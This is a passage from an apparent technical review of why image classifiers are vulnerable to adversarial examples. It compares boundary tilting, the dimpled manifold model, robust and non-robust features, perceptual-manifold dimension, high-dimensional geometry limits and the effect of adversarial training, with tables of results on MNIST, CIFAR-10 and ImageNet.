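They attributed type 2 to overfitting. To show how it arises, they altered the half-noise problem by replacing 5% of the images with pure noise while keeping the labels, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new data. A soft-margin SVM, which tolerates some training errors, tilted by only 3°. A hard-margin SVM has to classify every training image correctly, which it did by tilting 87°. By the formula for d, this tilt reduces the mean distance to the boundary from about 34 to about 1.6, equivalent to changing every pixel by 1.6% of its range. The resulting adversarial perturbations were barely perceptible and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks, although the classifier was linear.

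The same happened with real 3s and 7s. The SVM's boundary tilted by 4° at the strongest of seven levels of regularisation and by 83° at the weakest, and test error was lowest in between. With weak regularisation, training error fell almost to zero while test error rose, and the weight vector turned from a smooth picture into something like static. Tanay and Griffin also grouped the directions of pixel space by how much the digits vary along them. The overfitted boundaries tilted mainly along directions of low variance, but never along directions of no variance. Tilting along a direction of no variance doesn't change how well the boundary separates the training images, so training doesn't produce such a tilt.

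Regularisation worked only on raw pixels. When each pixel was first rescaled to the same variance, the most accurate SVM tilted by about 86°, and an attacker could change its classification by altering pixels outside the digit. After whitening, which equalises the variance in every principal direction of the data, the tilt was almost 90° and a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter the classification. Rounding errors partly explain why this change was so small, because they gave some variance to directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified it.

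These two SVMs are hard to place in the taxonomy, because both had slightly lower test error than the SVMs trained on raw pixels. Tanay and Griffin class the two SVMs' adversarial examples as type 2, which by definition requires a less tilted boundary that is at least as accurate. They did not produce such a boundary, so the vulnerability could equally be type 1, an unavoidable result of the extra accuracy.

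### Why weight decay controls the tilt

Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves a linear boundary where it is, so it isn't obvious why a penalty on large weights should change the boundary's angle. Tanay and Griffin (2018) attribute the change to the way the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, rescales the loss. An image's score is its distance from the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖. The SVM's hinge loss is 1 minus the score for the correct class, or zero if that is negative. The table shows this loss for three images.

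| Signed distance from the boundary | Loss when ‖w‖ = 10 | Loss when ‖w‖ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (misclassified) | 6 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

With large weights, correctly classified images add nothing to the loss unless they are very close to the boundary. Training can lower the loss only by correcting the misclassified images, and it will tilt the boundary as far as that requires. With small weights, every image counts, and its loss keeps falling as it gets further from the boundary. The average loss is then approximately

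$$R\approx a-c\,\lVert w\rVert\,d ,$$

where a and c are positive constants. For a given ‖w‖, minimising this loss means maximising the mean distance d, which makes the tilting angle zero. The logistic loss behaves in the same way at both extremes. Weight decay sets the length of w, and so sets the balance between correcting the last few training errors and keeping the boundary far from the average image.

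Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits, using 3,000 images of each digit and 81 regularisation strengths spanning eight orders of magnitude. Weaker regularisation lowered training error and brought the boundary closer to the data. Whether the boundary came very close depended on how hard the two digits were to tell apart, as comparing 7s and 9s with 0s and 1s shows. The regularisation that gave the lowest test error was again weaker than the one that put the boundary farthest from the data, so tuning a classifier for accuracy alone leaves some of the tilt in place.

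### From linear classifiers to networks

Near each image, a network's score is the length of the input gradient times an estimated distance to the boundary, so the gradient's length plays the role of ‖w‖. Weight decay shrinks the weights of every layer, which tends to shrink the gradient too. Tanay and Griffin therefore described strong weight decay as "a simple form of adversarial training".

They tested this by training LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST digits with a weight decay of either 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹. Stronger decay reduced test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. They then took one image of each digit and changed it along the gradient until the network assigned the next digit a probability of 0.95. With stronger decay, the changes had to be larger in L2 norm, and they made more sense to a human. Smaller weights also make a network less confident, which could have made a probability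 of 0.95 harder to reach. To prevent this, they rescaled the outputs so that both networks had the same median confidence on the test set.

The result qualifies the earlier report by Goodfellow and colleagues that penalising the weights of a digit-recognition network either stopped it from learning or brought no benefit. But the evidence is ten displayed images, with no measurement of robust accuracy, and Tanay and Griffin claimed only that weight decay helps "at least in simple setups".

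They also reported that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear. They left open whether this was a superficial problem, perhaps solvable by controlling the scale of the outputs, or a fundamental obstacle to this kind of first-order penalty. One likely reason is that weight decay acts on all the weights without regard to the data. In a deep network, the gradient at a particular image depends on how the layers combine there, so weight decay controls it only loosely. Roth and colleagues found that a penalty limiting each layer separately, also without regard to the data, gave almost no protection on CIFAR-10.

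The concession weakens the case that overfitting causes adversarial examples in deep networks. Tanay and Griffin had proposed in 2016 that these examples are also type 2, mainly because they look like the ones that overfitting produces in linear classifiers. Finding a regulariser that removed the problem would have been much stronger evidence, but they acknowledged that nobody knew how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible at all.

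### The dimpled manifold model

A later account also places the boundary close to the data, but does not attribute this to overfitting. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that the boundary of any ordinarily trained network follows the image manifold almost everywhere. For example, the possible inputs might fill a cube, with all the real images on a flat sheet halfway up, in scattered red and blue clusters. In the dimpled manifold model, the boundary is a nearly horizontal surface that dips just below each red cluster and rises just above each blue one, whereas it is usually pictured as vertical walls between the clusters.

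On this view, training has two phases. At first the boundary has a random orientation. Where it passes well above the sheet, the images of one class are on the wrong side and training pulls the boundary down towards them, while the images of the other class are already correct and have little effect. Where it passes below, training pulls it up. The boundary therefore moves mostly towards the sheet and soon lies close to it. In the second, slower phase, training pushes shallow dimples into the boundary to put each image on its correct side. The dimples can stay shallow because the network develops a steep gradient perpendicular to the sheet, which lets it classify an image confidently even when the boundary is only a short distance away.

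The same steep gradient lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny step. The step is nearly perpendicular to every direction in which real images differ, so it looks like noise rather than the other class. On this account, the steep gradient makes a network both easy to train and easy to fool, so any method that limits the gradient in all directions should make training harder and reduce accuracy.

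Shamir and colleagues conclude that adversarial training only deepens the dimples. If a typical image is at distance ε from the boundary and its adversarial example lies the same distance beyond it, training on the adversarial example pushes the dimple about 2ε deeper. The boundary moves away from the training images but remains wrapped around the manifold. As the dimples deepen, the gradient turns partly towards real differences between the classes, which would explain why attacks on adversarially trained networks produce changes that look more like the target class. They demonstrate the deepening with a three-dimensional example.

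They suggest that training on random noise should deepen the dimples too, since most directions lead off the manifold. But attacks still fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' noise-trained digit network most of the time, which is evidence against this.

### Experiments on the dimpled manifold model

The two phases are easy to see when the data are simple. Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network on points along a line in a plane, and then on points in a flat sheet in three dimensions. In both cases the boundary moved close to the data in the first few passes and then developed dimples. They used weight decay throughout, so at that strength it didn't stop the boundary from moving close to the data.

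For CIFAR-10, they could track only the average distance from the test images to the decision boundary of a ResNet-50, a standard deep network. This distance dropped quickly in the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further, as the model predicts. But it was already small before training began, which they attribute to the high dimension of the input. This is compatible with the hypothesis in *Adversarial Spheres*, by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, that errors close to the data naturally result from high-dimensional geometry.

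They also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks off it. To approximate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and reconstructs it from that code. Small changes to the code give the directions along the manifold, which number 16 of 784 for MNIST, 128 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and 3,584 of 150,528 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Melamed's web copy of the paper, *The dimpled Manifold Model*, gives the average L2 distance to an adversarial example for each kind of attack. The last column gives √(n/k), where n is the total number of directions and k is the number along the manifold. The paper calculates this as the expected ratio of a random vector's length to the length of its part along the manifold. The attack distances would be expected to have the same ratio if the gradient were spread evenly over all directions.

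| Images | Unrestricted attack | Off the manifold | Along the manifold | Along the manifold ÷ unrestricted | Ratio for an evenly spread gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 1.05 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.305 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.152 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

An attacker who has to stay on the manifold needs to go roughly four to six times as far as an unconstrained one, and the changes become meaningful. For example, one such attack turned an aeroplane into a bird by colouring the plane and shortening its wings. An attacker who has to leave the manifold needs to go almost no farther than an unconstrained one. This fits a boundary that is closest in the off-manifold directions, and it counts against the picture of vertical walls, where the shortest route to the boundary would run along the manifold.

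It is weaker evidence that networks specifically develop steep gradients off the manifold. Nearly all directions in pixel space are off the manifold, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to it. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the ratio was larger than an evenly spread gradient would produce. Shamir and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the angle of unrestricted attacks directly. The perturbations were closer to perpendicular than random vectors on CIFAR-10, but further from it on MNIST and ImageNet. They suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can already handle it.

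The autoencoder also approximates the manifold only coarsely. On CIFAR-10, images were on average 7.88 away from their reconstructions, about 26 times the distance to their nearest adversarial examples. The autoencoder may still have captured the right directions, but it cannot locate the manifold at the scale of an adversarial change.

### Objections to the dimpled manifold model

Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with the first version of the paper in a June 2021 video. He presented his objections as personal opinion. According to the description on Let's Play Index, he contrasted the paper with a "stretchy feature model", and he posted his replication code as *dimple_test.ipynb* (2021).

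The main open problem that Shamir and colleagues identify is why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Two decision boundaries can lie close to the same manifold but have dimples in different places or be steep in different off-manifold directions. The linear explanation accounts for at least part of this transfer between networks.

Other researchers question whether off-manifold directions are as uninformative as the model implies. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* treats them as carrying subtle features that vary little but help distinguish the classes. Gradient descent learns slowly along these directions. If the high-variance features can't separate the classes alone, a network remains fragile when training stops before it has learned the subtle ones. Tanay and Griffin gave nearly the opposite diagnosis,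 that networks rely too much on low-variance directions. Both accounts can hold if some low-variance directions carry real information and others carry only noise from the training set, but then variance alone isn't enough to determine which directions a regulariser should suppress.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) raises a more direct difficulty. According to a conference reviewer's summary, it found that adversarial attacks exploit a small set of directions to which networks are especially sensitive. When the researchers projected ordinary images onto those directions alone, the networks kept most of their accuracy. Real images must therefore differ along these directions in ways that predict the label, so a penalty that made the network insensitive to them could remove much of its accuracy along with its vulnerability.

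## The view that closeness is a symptom of what networks learn

If the directions that attacks exploit also help to predict the label, the most accurate boundary may have to lie close to the data. Several researchers therefore accept that the boundary is close and look for the cause in the patterns that networks learn, in how much of image space a network assigns to each class, or in high-dimensional geometry. On these accounts, a penalty that acts only around each training image treats a symptom, and how far the penalty can succeed depends on the cause.

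### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

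$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0 .$$

It is robust if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its prediction with a small change. Ordinary training selects features only for how well they predict the label, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as a tail or a pair of ears. On this view, the boundary lies close to the data because a small change removes evidence that the network uses. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns.

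To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images that look mislabelled. They chose a target class for each training image and altered the image, within an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, until an ordinary network gave it the target label. They stored the altered image under that label, so a person might see a dog labelled as a cat. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

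| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on a nine-class version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, each class always shifted to the same other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With random targets, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its label, so the new network must have learned from the perturbations. If the classes are shifted instead, the visible content predicts the wrong label, and a network that relied on it would get almost every test image wrong.

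Robust features may explain part of the random-target result. An attack towards "cat" may add a faint trace of a robust cat feature, and a network can learn from that trace because the visible content of the images doesn't predict their labels. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target images, but only 6.8%, below chance, after training on the shifted ones. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.) The shifted-class result is therefore the stronger evidence.

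Learning from adversarial perturbations helps a network classify new images. It would not help if the perturbations exploited only accidents of one training set, so this result counts against overfitting as the whole cause of the boundary's closeness to the data. Stronger regularisation of the usual kind would not remove the features that the perturbations exploit, because those features improve test accuracy.

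### Building robustness into the data

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For every CIFAR-10 training image x, they took another training image at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same values as x in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the altered image the label of x. Features that the adversarially trained network does not use keep their values from the random starting image, so they no longer predict the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

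| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, "robustified" images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The network trained on robustified images had some robustness even though its training included no attacks, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. But the robustified images were made using an adversarially trained network, and training on them produced less than a third of that network's robustness at the larger perturbation budget.

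### What adversarial training does to brittle features

A simplified problem shows the trade-off exactly. Suppose that two classes follow normal distributions centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The best ordinary classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, so it leans heavily on inputs that vary little within a class. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for a slight relaxation of the problem and small budgets, that L2 adversarial training learns the same μ but replaces Σ with

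$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}.$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ shrinks as the budget grows. The added multiple of I makes every direction look noisier than it is, which matters most for directions with little real noise.

For example, suppose one input averages ±1 with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ordinary classifier gives them weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but only 9% if an attacker can move the point by 0.2. If λ is set to 10, the weights become 0.84 and 0.85. Clean accuracy falls to 86.4%, and accuracy under the same attack rises to 79%.

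On this account, adversarial training can reduce vulnerability by making the network rely less on brittle features, but this lowers clean accuracy. It should also need more training data, because it discards part of the information in each image. Accuracy doesn't have to fall in every case, however. Ilyas and colleagues describe another problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust boundary exists, but only adversarial training finds it.

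### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry almost no useful features. He changed the PGD attack so that it fooled one network but not ten others trained on the same data. At a budget of 8/255 in L∞, these examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one 0.8% of the time. Ordinary PGD examples fooled them 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-class experiment with the new examples, accuracy on ordinary test images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD examples. He called the new examples bugs, meaning faults of one particular classifier.

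In a second demonstration, overfitting causes such faults. Nakkiran made all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With pixel values between about −1 and 1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was still robust after one pass through the data. This is the overfitting that Tanay and Griffin described, here in a deep network, and stopping training early prevents it.

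Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never attributed all adversarial examples to features. If some come from useful features, fixing the bugs will not remove the vulnerability. They added that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, which supports their explanation of transfer. Nakkiran also objected to their definition, because for any robust feature one can define a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all real data. Ilyas and colleagues had conceded that their definition does not fully match the intuition, so their case rests more on the experiments than on the definition.

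### Separating bugs from features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks exploit each weakness. They trained four extra copies of a network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack. They divided the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes concerned. A score near 0 means the attack hardly changes the copies' output, so the example is a bug in the attacked network. A score near 1 means the attack changes their output about as much as a real change of class would. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with a 100-step targeted attack.

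| Network | Attack budget, L∞ | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Small attacks mostly exploit bugs, and larger ones mostly alter features. Adversarial training makes both kinds of attack harder. The average change needed to alter features rose from 0.013 of the pixel range (about 3/255) to 0.051 (about 13/255). Crawford and colleagues also describe a "striking resilience" to bugs, but more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network at 8/255 still used them. The 0.2% for the ordinary network does not mean that it has few bugs within that budget, because standard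 PGD does not look for bugs specifically. When Nakkiran looked for them, he could find one for almost every image.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, separated bugs from brittle features most clearly. It cut the share of bugs among successful attacks at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack to 79.1%. But the change needed to alter features stayed at 0.013, and accuracy at 8/255 was 0.6%. Regularisation without adversarial inputs can therefore remove many bugs, but protection at the usual budget seems to require a method that also discourages brittle features.

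Crawford and colleagues used the same score to re-examine robustified data. In their replication, a network trained on it had 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken such a gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. If bugs explained the gap, most successful attacks on the new network should score near 0, but only 9.6% scored below 0.1. Crawford and colleagues also built a second dataset from the new network's hidden layer, and its images resembled those built from an ordinary network. They concluded that non-robust features had come back.

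This could happen if robust features contain brittle ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that a network may respond to a small, highly predictive part of a meaningful pattern, such as a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can alter without changing the rest. Ordinary training on images of whole cats can teach a network to rely on the whiskers again. Changing the data once would then not be a substitute for attacking the network throughout training.

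The extra copies share the attacked network's architecture and training method, so they may all share its blind spots. The score counts a blind spot they all share as a feature, even if nothing in the data corresponds to it.

### How much of image space a class takes up

Another proposed cause concerns how the network labels inputs far from any natural image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with probability above 0.9, which they call the network's perceptual manifold for that class. Most of these inputs need not look like anything to a person.

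To sample the set for "cat", they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat". After each step they clip the pixel values to the permitted range, and they stop once the probability passes 0.9. From up to a million such images they compute the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal directions, and from these the participation ratio:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

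The participation ratio measures how many directions share the variance. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 2, while variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 1.2, because one direction dominates. If every direction has the same variance, the ratio equals the number of directions.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. For CLIP, which is trained to match images with text, it was over 135,000, and a string of random letters produced as high a ratio as "a photo of a bedroom".

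Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust networks. As the ratio fell, the squared L2 distance from a random noise image to the perceptual manifold rose from near zero to about 600. They plot both relationships but give no correlation coefficients. A smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

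A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 150 for the most robust ones. For natural images it gave 20 to 24. The estimates for networks are lower bounds, because the method needs far more samples in high dimensions.

### Why a set that fills the space is near everything

The distance from a point to a flat sheet comes only from the directions in which the sheet does not extend. Two random noise images differ by 1/6 on average in squared value for each of the 3,072 numbers, which gives a squared distance of 512. If a set extends without limit in d directions, only the other directions contribute:

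$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\approx\frac{3072-d}{6}.$$

This gives 510 for 10 directions and 2 for 3,060 directions. Salvatore and colleagues use a more realistic model, an ellipsoid of limited size. In their simulations, the squared distance was about 500 in low dimensions and about 50 when the ellipsoid extended in every direction.

However, the size of the set matters as much as its dimension. A tiny ball extends in all 3,072 directions and is still far from almost every image. If the network's output varies continuously with the input, every perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions, because any image with a probability strictly above 0.9 has a small neighbourhood in which the probability also stays above 0.9. The participation ratio therefore measures how evenly the samples spread out, and whether a high ratio implies a short distance depends on how far the set extends.

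The sampling method also means the two measurements aren't independent. Each sample starts as uniform noise, which varies equally in all directions. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. If an ordinary network reaches a probability of 0.9 after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise, so the ratio must be near 3,060. In that case, the high ratio follows from the short distance and doesn't explain it.

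Differences in confidence may account for another part of the correlation. On correctly classified test images, robust networks typically give the right class a probability of 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore harder for a robust network to reach, which by itself would push its perceptual manifold further away. Salvatore and colleagues did not vary the participation ratio while holding the rest of the training fixed, so their comparison does not show whether a lower ratio causes robustness or robust training produces both. A direct test would be to train a network to have a small perceptual manifold without showing it attacked images, and then measure its robust accuracy.

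The account predicts that adversarial training helps to the extent that it shrinks the perceptual manifolds, and that vulnerability will remain until they have about as few dimensions as the natural classes. One observation supports this. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, samples from the horse, dog and deer classes, which had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, became recognisable, while samples from classes with much higher ratios looked like noise.

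The simple distance formula doesn't support the second half of the prediction. It gives a squared distance of 470 for a ratio of 250 and 510 for a ratio of 10, so lowering the ratio further would add little. The measured distances don't support it either. A squared distance of 600 is an L2 distance of about 24, and distances from natural images were only slightly shorter. A budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74, but attacks within it still fool the most robust networks on a substantial share of images. Many of these adversarial examples probably lie just across the decision boundary, where the network is much less than 90% confident. The measured distances are upper limits, since gradient ascent needn't find the nearest point, but they are far larger than 1.74. The perceptual manifold therefore seems to explain the confident mistakes of ordinary networks better than the remaining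 mistakes of robust ones.

### Errors that high dimension brings close

Other researchers have asked whether geometry sets a limit that no training method can overcome. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors by moving points along their own sphere, which doesn't change their true label. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors lie on the data manifold, so a boundary that is close only in off-manifold directions cannot explain them.

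Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with an error rate μ on the inner sphere has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where n is the dimension and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. The safest arrangement gathers all the errors in a cap around one pole, but in 500 dimensions a cap covering 1% of the sphere comes within about 0.10 of the plane of the equator. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

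On data like these, adversarial training can make a classifier much more robust only by making it much more accurate. The feature account predicts nearly the opposite, that a classifier loses accuracy as it becomes more robust. CIFAR-10 fits the feature account better, since adversarial training lowers clean accuracy there but still raises robust accuracy.

The theorem also applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it does not constrain one that makes none. A simpler network, whose units square their inputs, learned a perfect boundary from 50 million points. When trained on one million points, it learned wrong values for 325 of the 500 coefficients that define the boundary, although its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) obtains a robust classifier for the spheres using a graph that links nearby data points.

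### Limits for any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that does not depend on the error rate. They treat images as points in a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1, and assume that each class has a bounded probability density with a maximum U. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another label, with a probability of at least

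$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If a class is spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and at ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.94%. A distance of 1 is short, since two random noise images of CIFAR-10 size are about 22.6 apart.

This guarantee does not cover photographs because they are so concentrated. Suppose that a class varies freely in 10 directions but within only a tenth of the range in each of the other 3,062. Its density is then about 10³⁰⁶², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 33.5, which is more than the distance between two random images. The formula also guarantees nothing at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, because the term it subtracts is about 5 even when U is 1, which makes the guaranteed probability negative. A tighter version helps only when the classifier gives the class a small share of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues concluded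 that the distribution of the data, rather than the dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability, and they constructed a class of images for which higher dimension makes no difference.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, allow for low-dimensional data by assuming that a smooth generator turns a code of k random, normally distributed numbers into an image. If two classes each take up half of the possible codes, at least 95% of codes are within a distance of 2 of the other class, however large k is. Because the generator is smooth, a small change in the code produces a limited change in the image, which limits how robust any classifier can be. When k is 1,000, two random codes are typically about 45 apart, so a step of 2 is slight. When k is 10, they are about 4.5 apart, and the same step could change the picture visibly. The low dimension of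 natural image classes therefore weakens the limit on robustness.

Theorems that cover every classifier also cover human vision, because a person's labels divide the set of possible images into classes. If the theorems applied to photographs at very small distances, a barely visible change could turn most photographs into something that a person would label differently, and it cannot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that concentration in high dimensions probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It notes that real images are not spread evenly over a sphere and that the usual norms do not measure how different two pictures look to a person.

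Geometry may still set some upper limit on robust accuracy. If so, adversarial training could approach that limit, but no method could exceed it. Ilyas and colleagues point out that such a limit cannot fully explain why ordinary networks fail, since researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on the same standard datasets.

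## Whether adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data

A classifier is robust at an image only if the boundary is more than ε away, so any gain in robust accuracy means the boundary has moved for some images. Tanay and Griffin's explanation also requires the boundary to stop running alongside the data, which for a linear classifier means that it stops tilting. Whether adversarial training has this effect depends on the size of the budget and on how the penalty on sensitivity interacts with the loss.

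### Why lower sensitivity is not enough

The distance from an image to the decision boundary is roughly the score divided by the length of its input gradient. A score of 4 and a gradient of length 8 give a distance of about 0.5. If training halves both, the network becomes half as sensitive to changes in the input, but it is just as easy to fool because the distance stays the same.

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) shows that in a ReLU network with no offsets or normalisation, multiplying the weights of all l layers by λ multiplies the scores by λˡ. Shrinking every weight in a ten-layer network by 10% therefore cuts the scores and gradients by 65% without moving the decision boundary.

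This kind of rescaling raises the loss. In the example above, halving the score increases the logistic loss on the image from 0.018 to 0.127. To keep both the loss and the gradient low, training has to raise the score relative to the gradient, which moves the boundary away from the image. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, say that the ordinary loss in adversarial training orients the boundary and the gradient penalty smooths the scores. The penalty alone would favour a network that gives every image the same score.

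A gradient penalty can also leave the boundary almost where it was. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with an earlier gradient penalty and got 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Finlay and Oberman's penalty reduced clean accuracy more, but it did move the boundary.

### A toy case with one noisy point

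Tanay and Griffin's article illustrates overfitting with a single noisy point, and a similar example shows what the perturbation budget does. Suppose the training set has three points in a plane: (1, 0) labelled plus, (−1, 0) labelled minus, and a noisy point (−0.2, 0.1) labelled plus. The boundary is a straight line through the origin, tilted by an angle θ from vertical. The first two points are each a distance cos θ from it. The noisy point's signed distance is 0.1 sin θ − 0.2 cos θ, which is positive only when θ is above 63.4°.

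Any boundary that classifies all three points correctly is therefore strongly tilted. The largest L2 budget at which all three can be safe is 0.083, with the boundary tilted at 85.2°. An upright boundary would be at a distance of 1 from the two main points, but it would misclassify the noisy one.

With a budget of 0.05, every tilt between 76.4° and 87.1° keeps all three points safe, so adversarial training need not straighten the boundary. It also rules out the tilts between 63.4° and 76.4°, which are less extreme and still fit the clean points. With the logistic loss and no weight decay, ordinary training and adversarial training at this budget both lower the loss towards zero as the weights grow. The points closest to the boundary then account for almost all of the remaining loss, so both methods approach the same boundary, at 85.2°.

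With a budget of 0.5, no boundary can protect the noisy point, because it is only 0.22 from the origin. The loss can't approach zero, and training has to balance the noisy point against the other two. For budgets between 0.083 and 0.60, setting the derivatives of the worst-case logistic loss to zero gives

$$12\sin\theta+\cos\theta=\frac1\varepsilon .$$

| L2 budget ε | Tilt that training approaches | Distance from the boundary to the two main points |
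|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 85.2° | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | 85.2° | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 19.8° | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 4.8° | 0.996 |

Adversarial training can therefore remove the tilt completely or not affect it at all, depending on whether the budget is larger than the margin at which the classifier can still fit its noisy points. A budget above 0.60 is too large, because setting all the weights to zero then gives the lowest loss, even though a boundary could protect the two main points up to a budget of 1. Strong weight decay leads to a tilt of 3.2° without any attack, since it makes training maximise the mean distance to the boundary.

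### Shifting the data or rescaling the loss

Galloway and colleagues describe the same contrast in general terms. An L2 attack brings every point closer to the wrong side by ε. With a linear classifier's score written as ‖w‖ times the signed distance d(x), the logistic loss becomes

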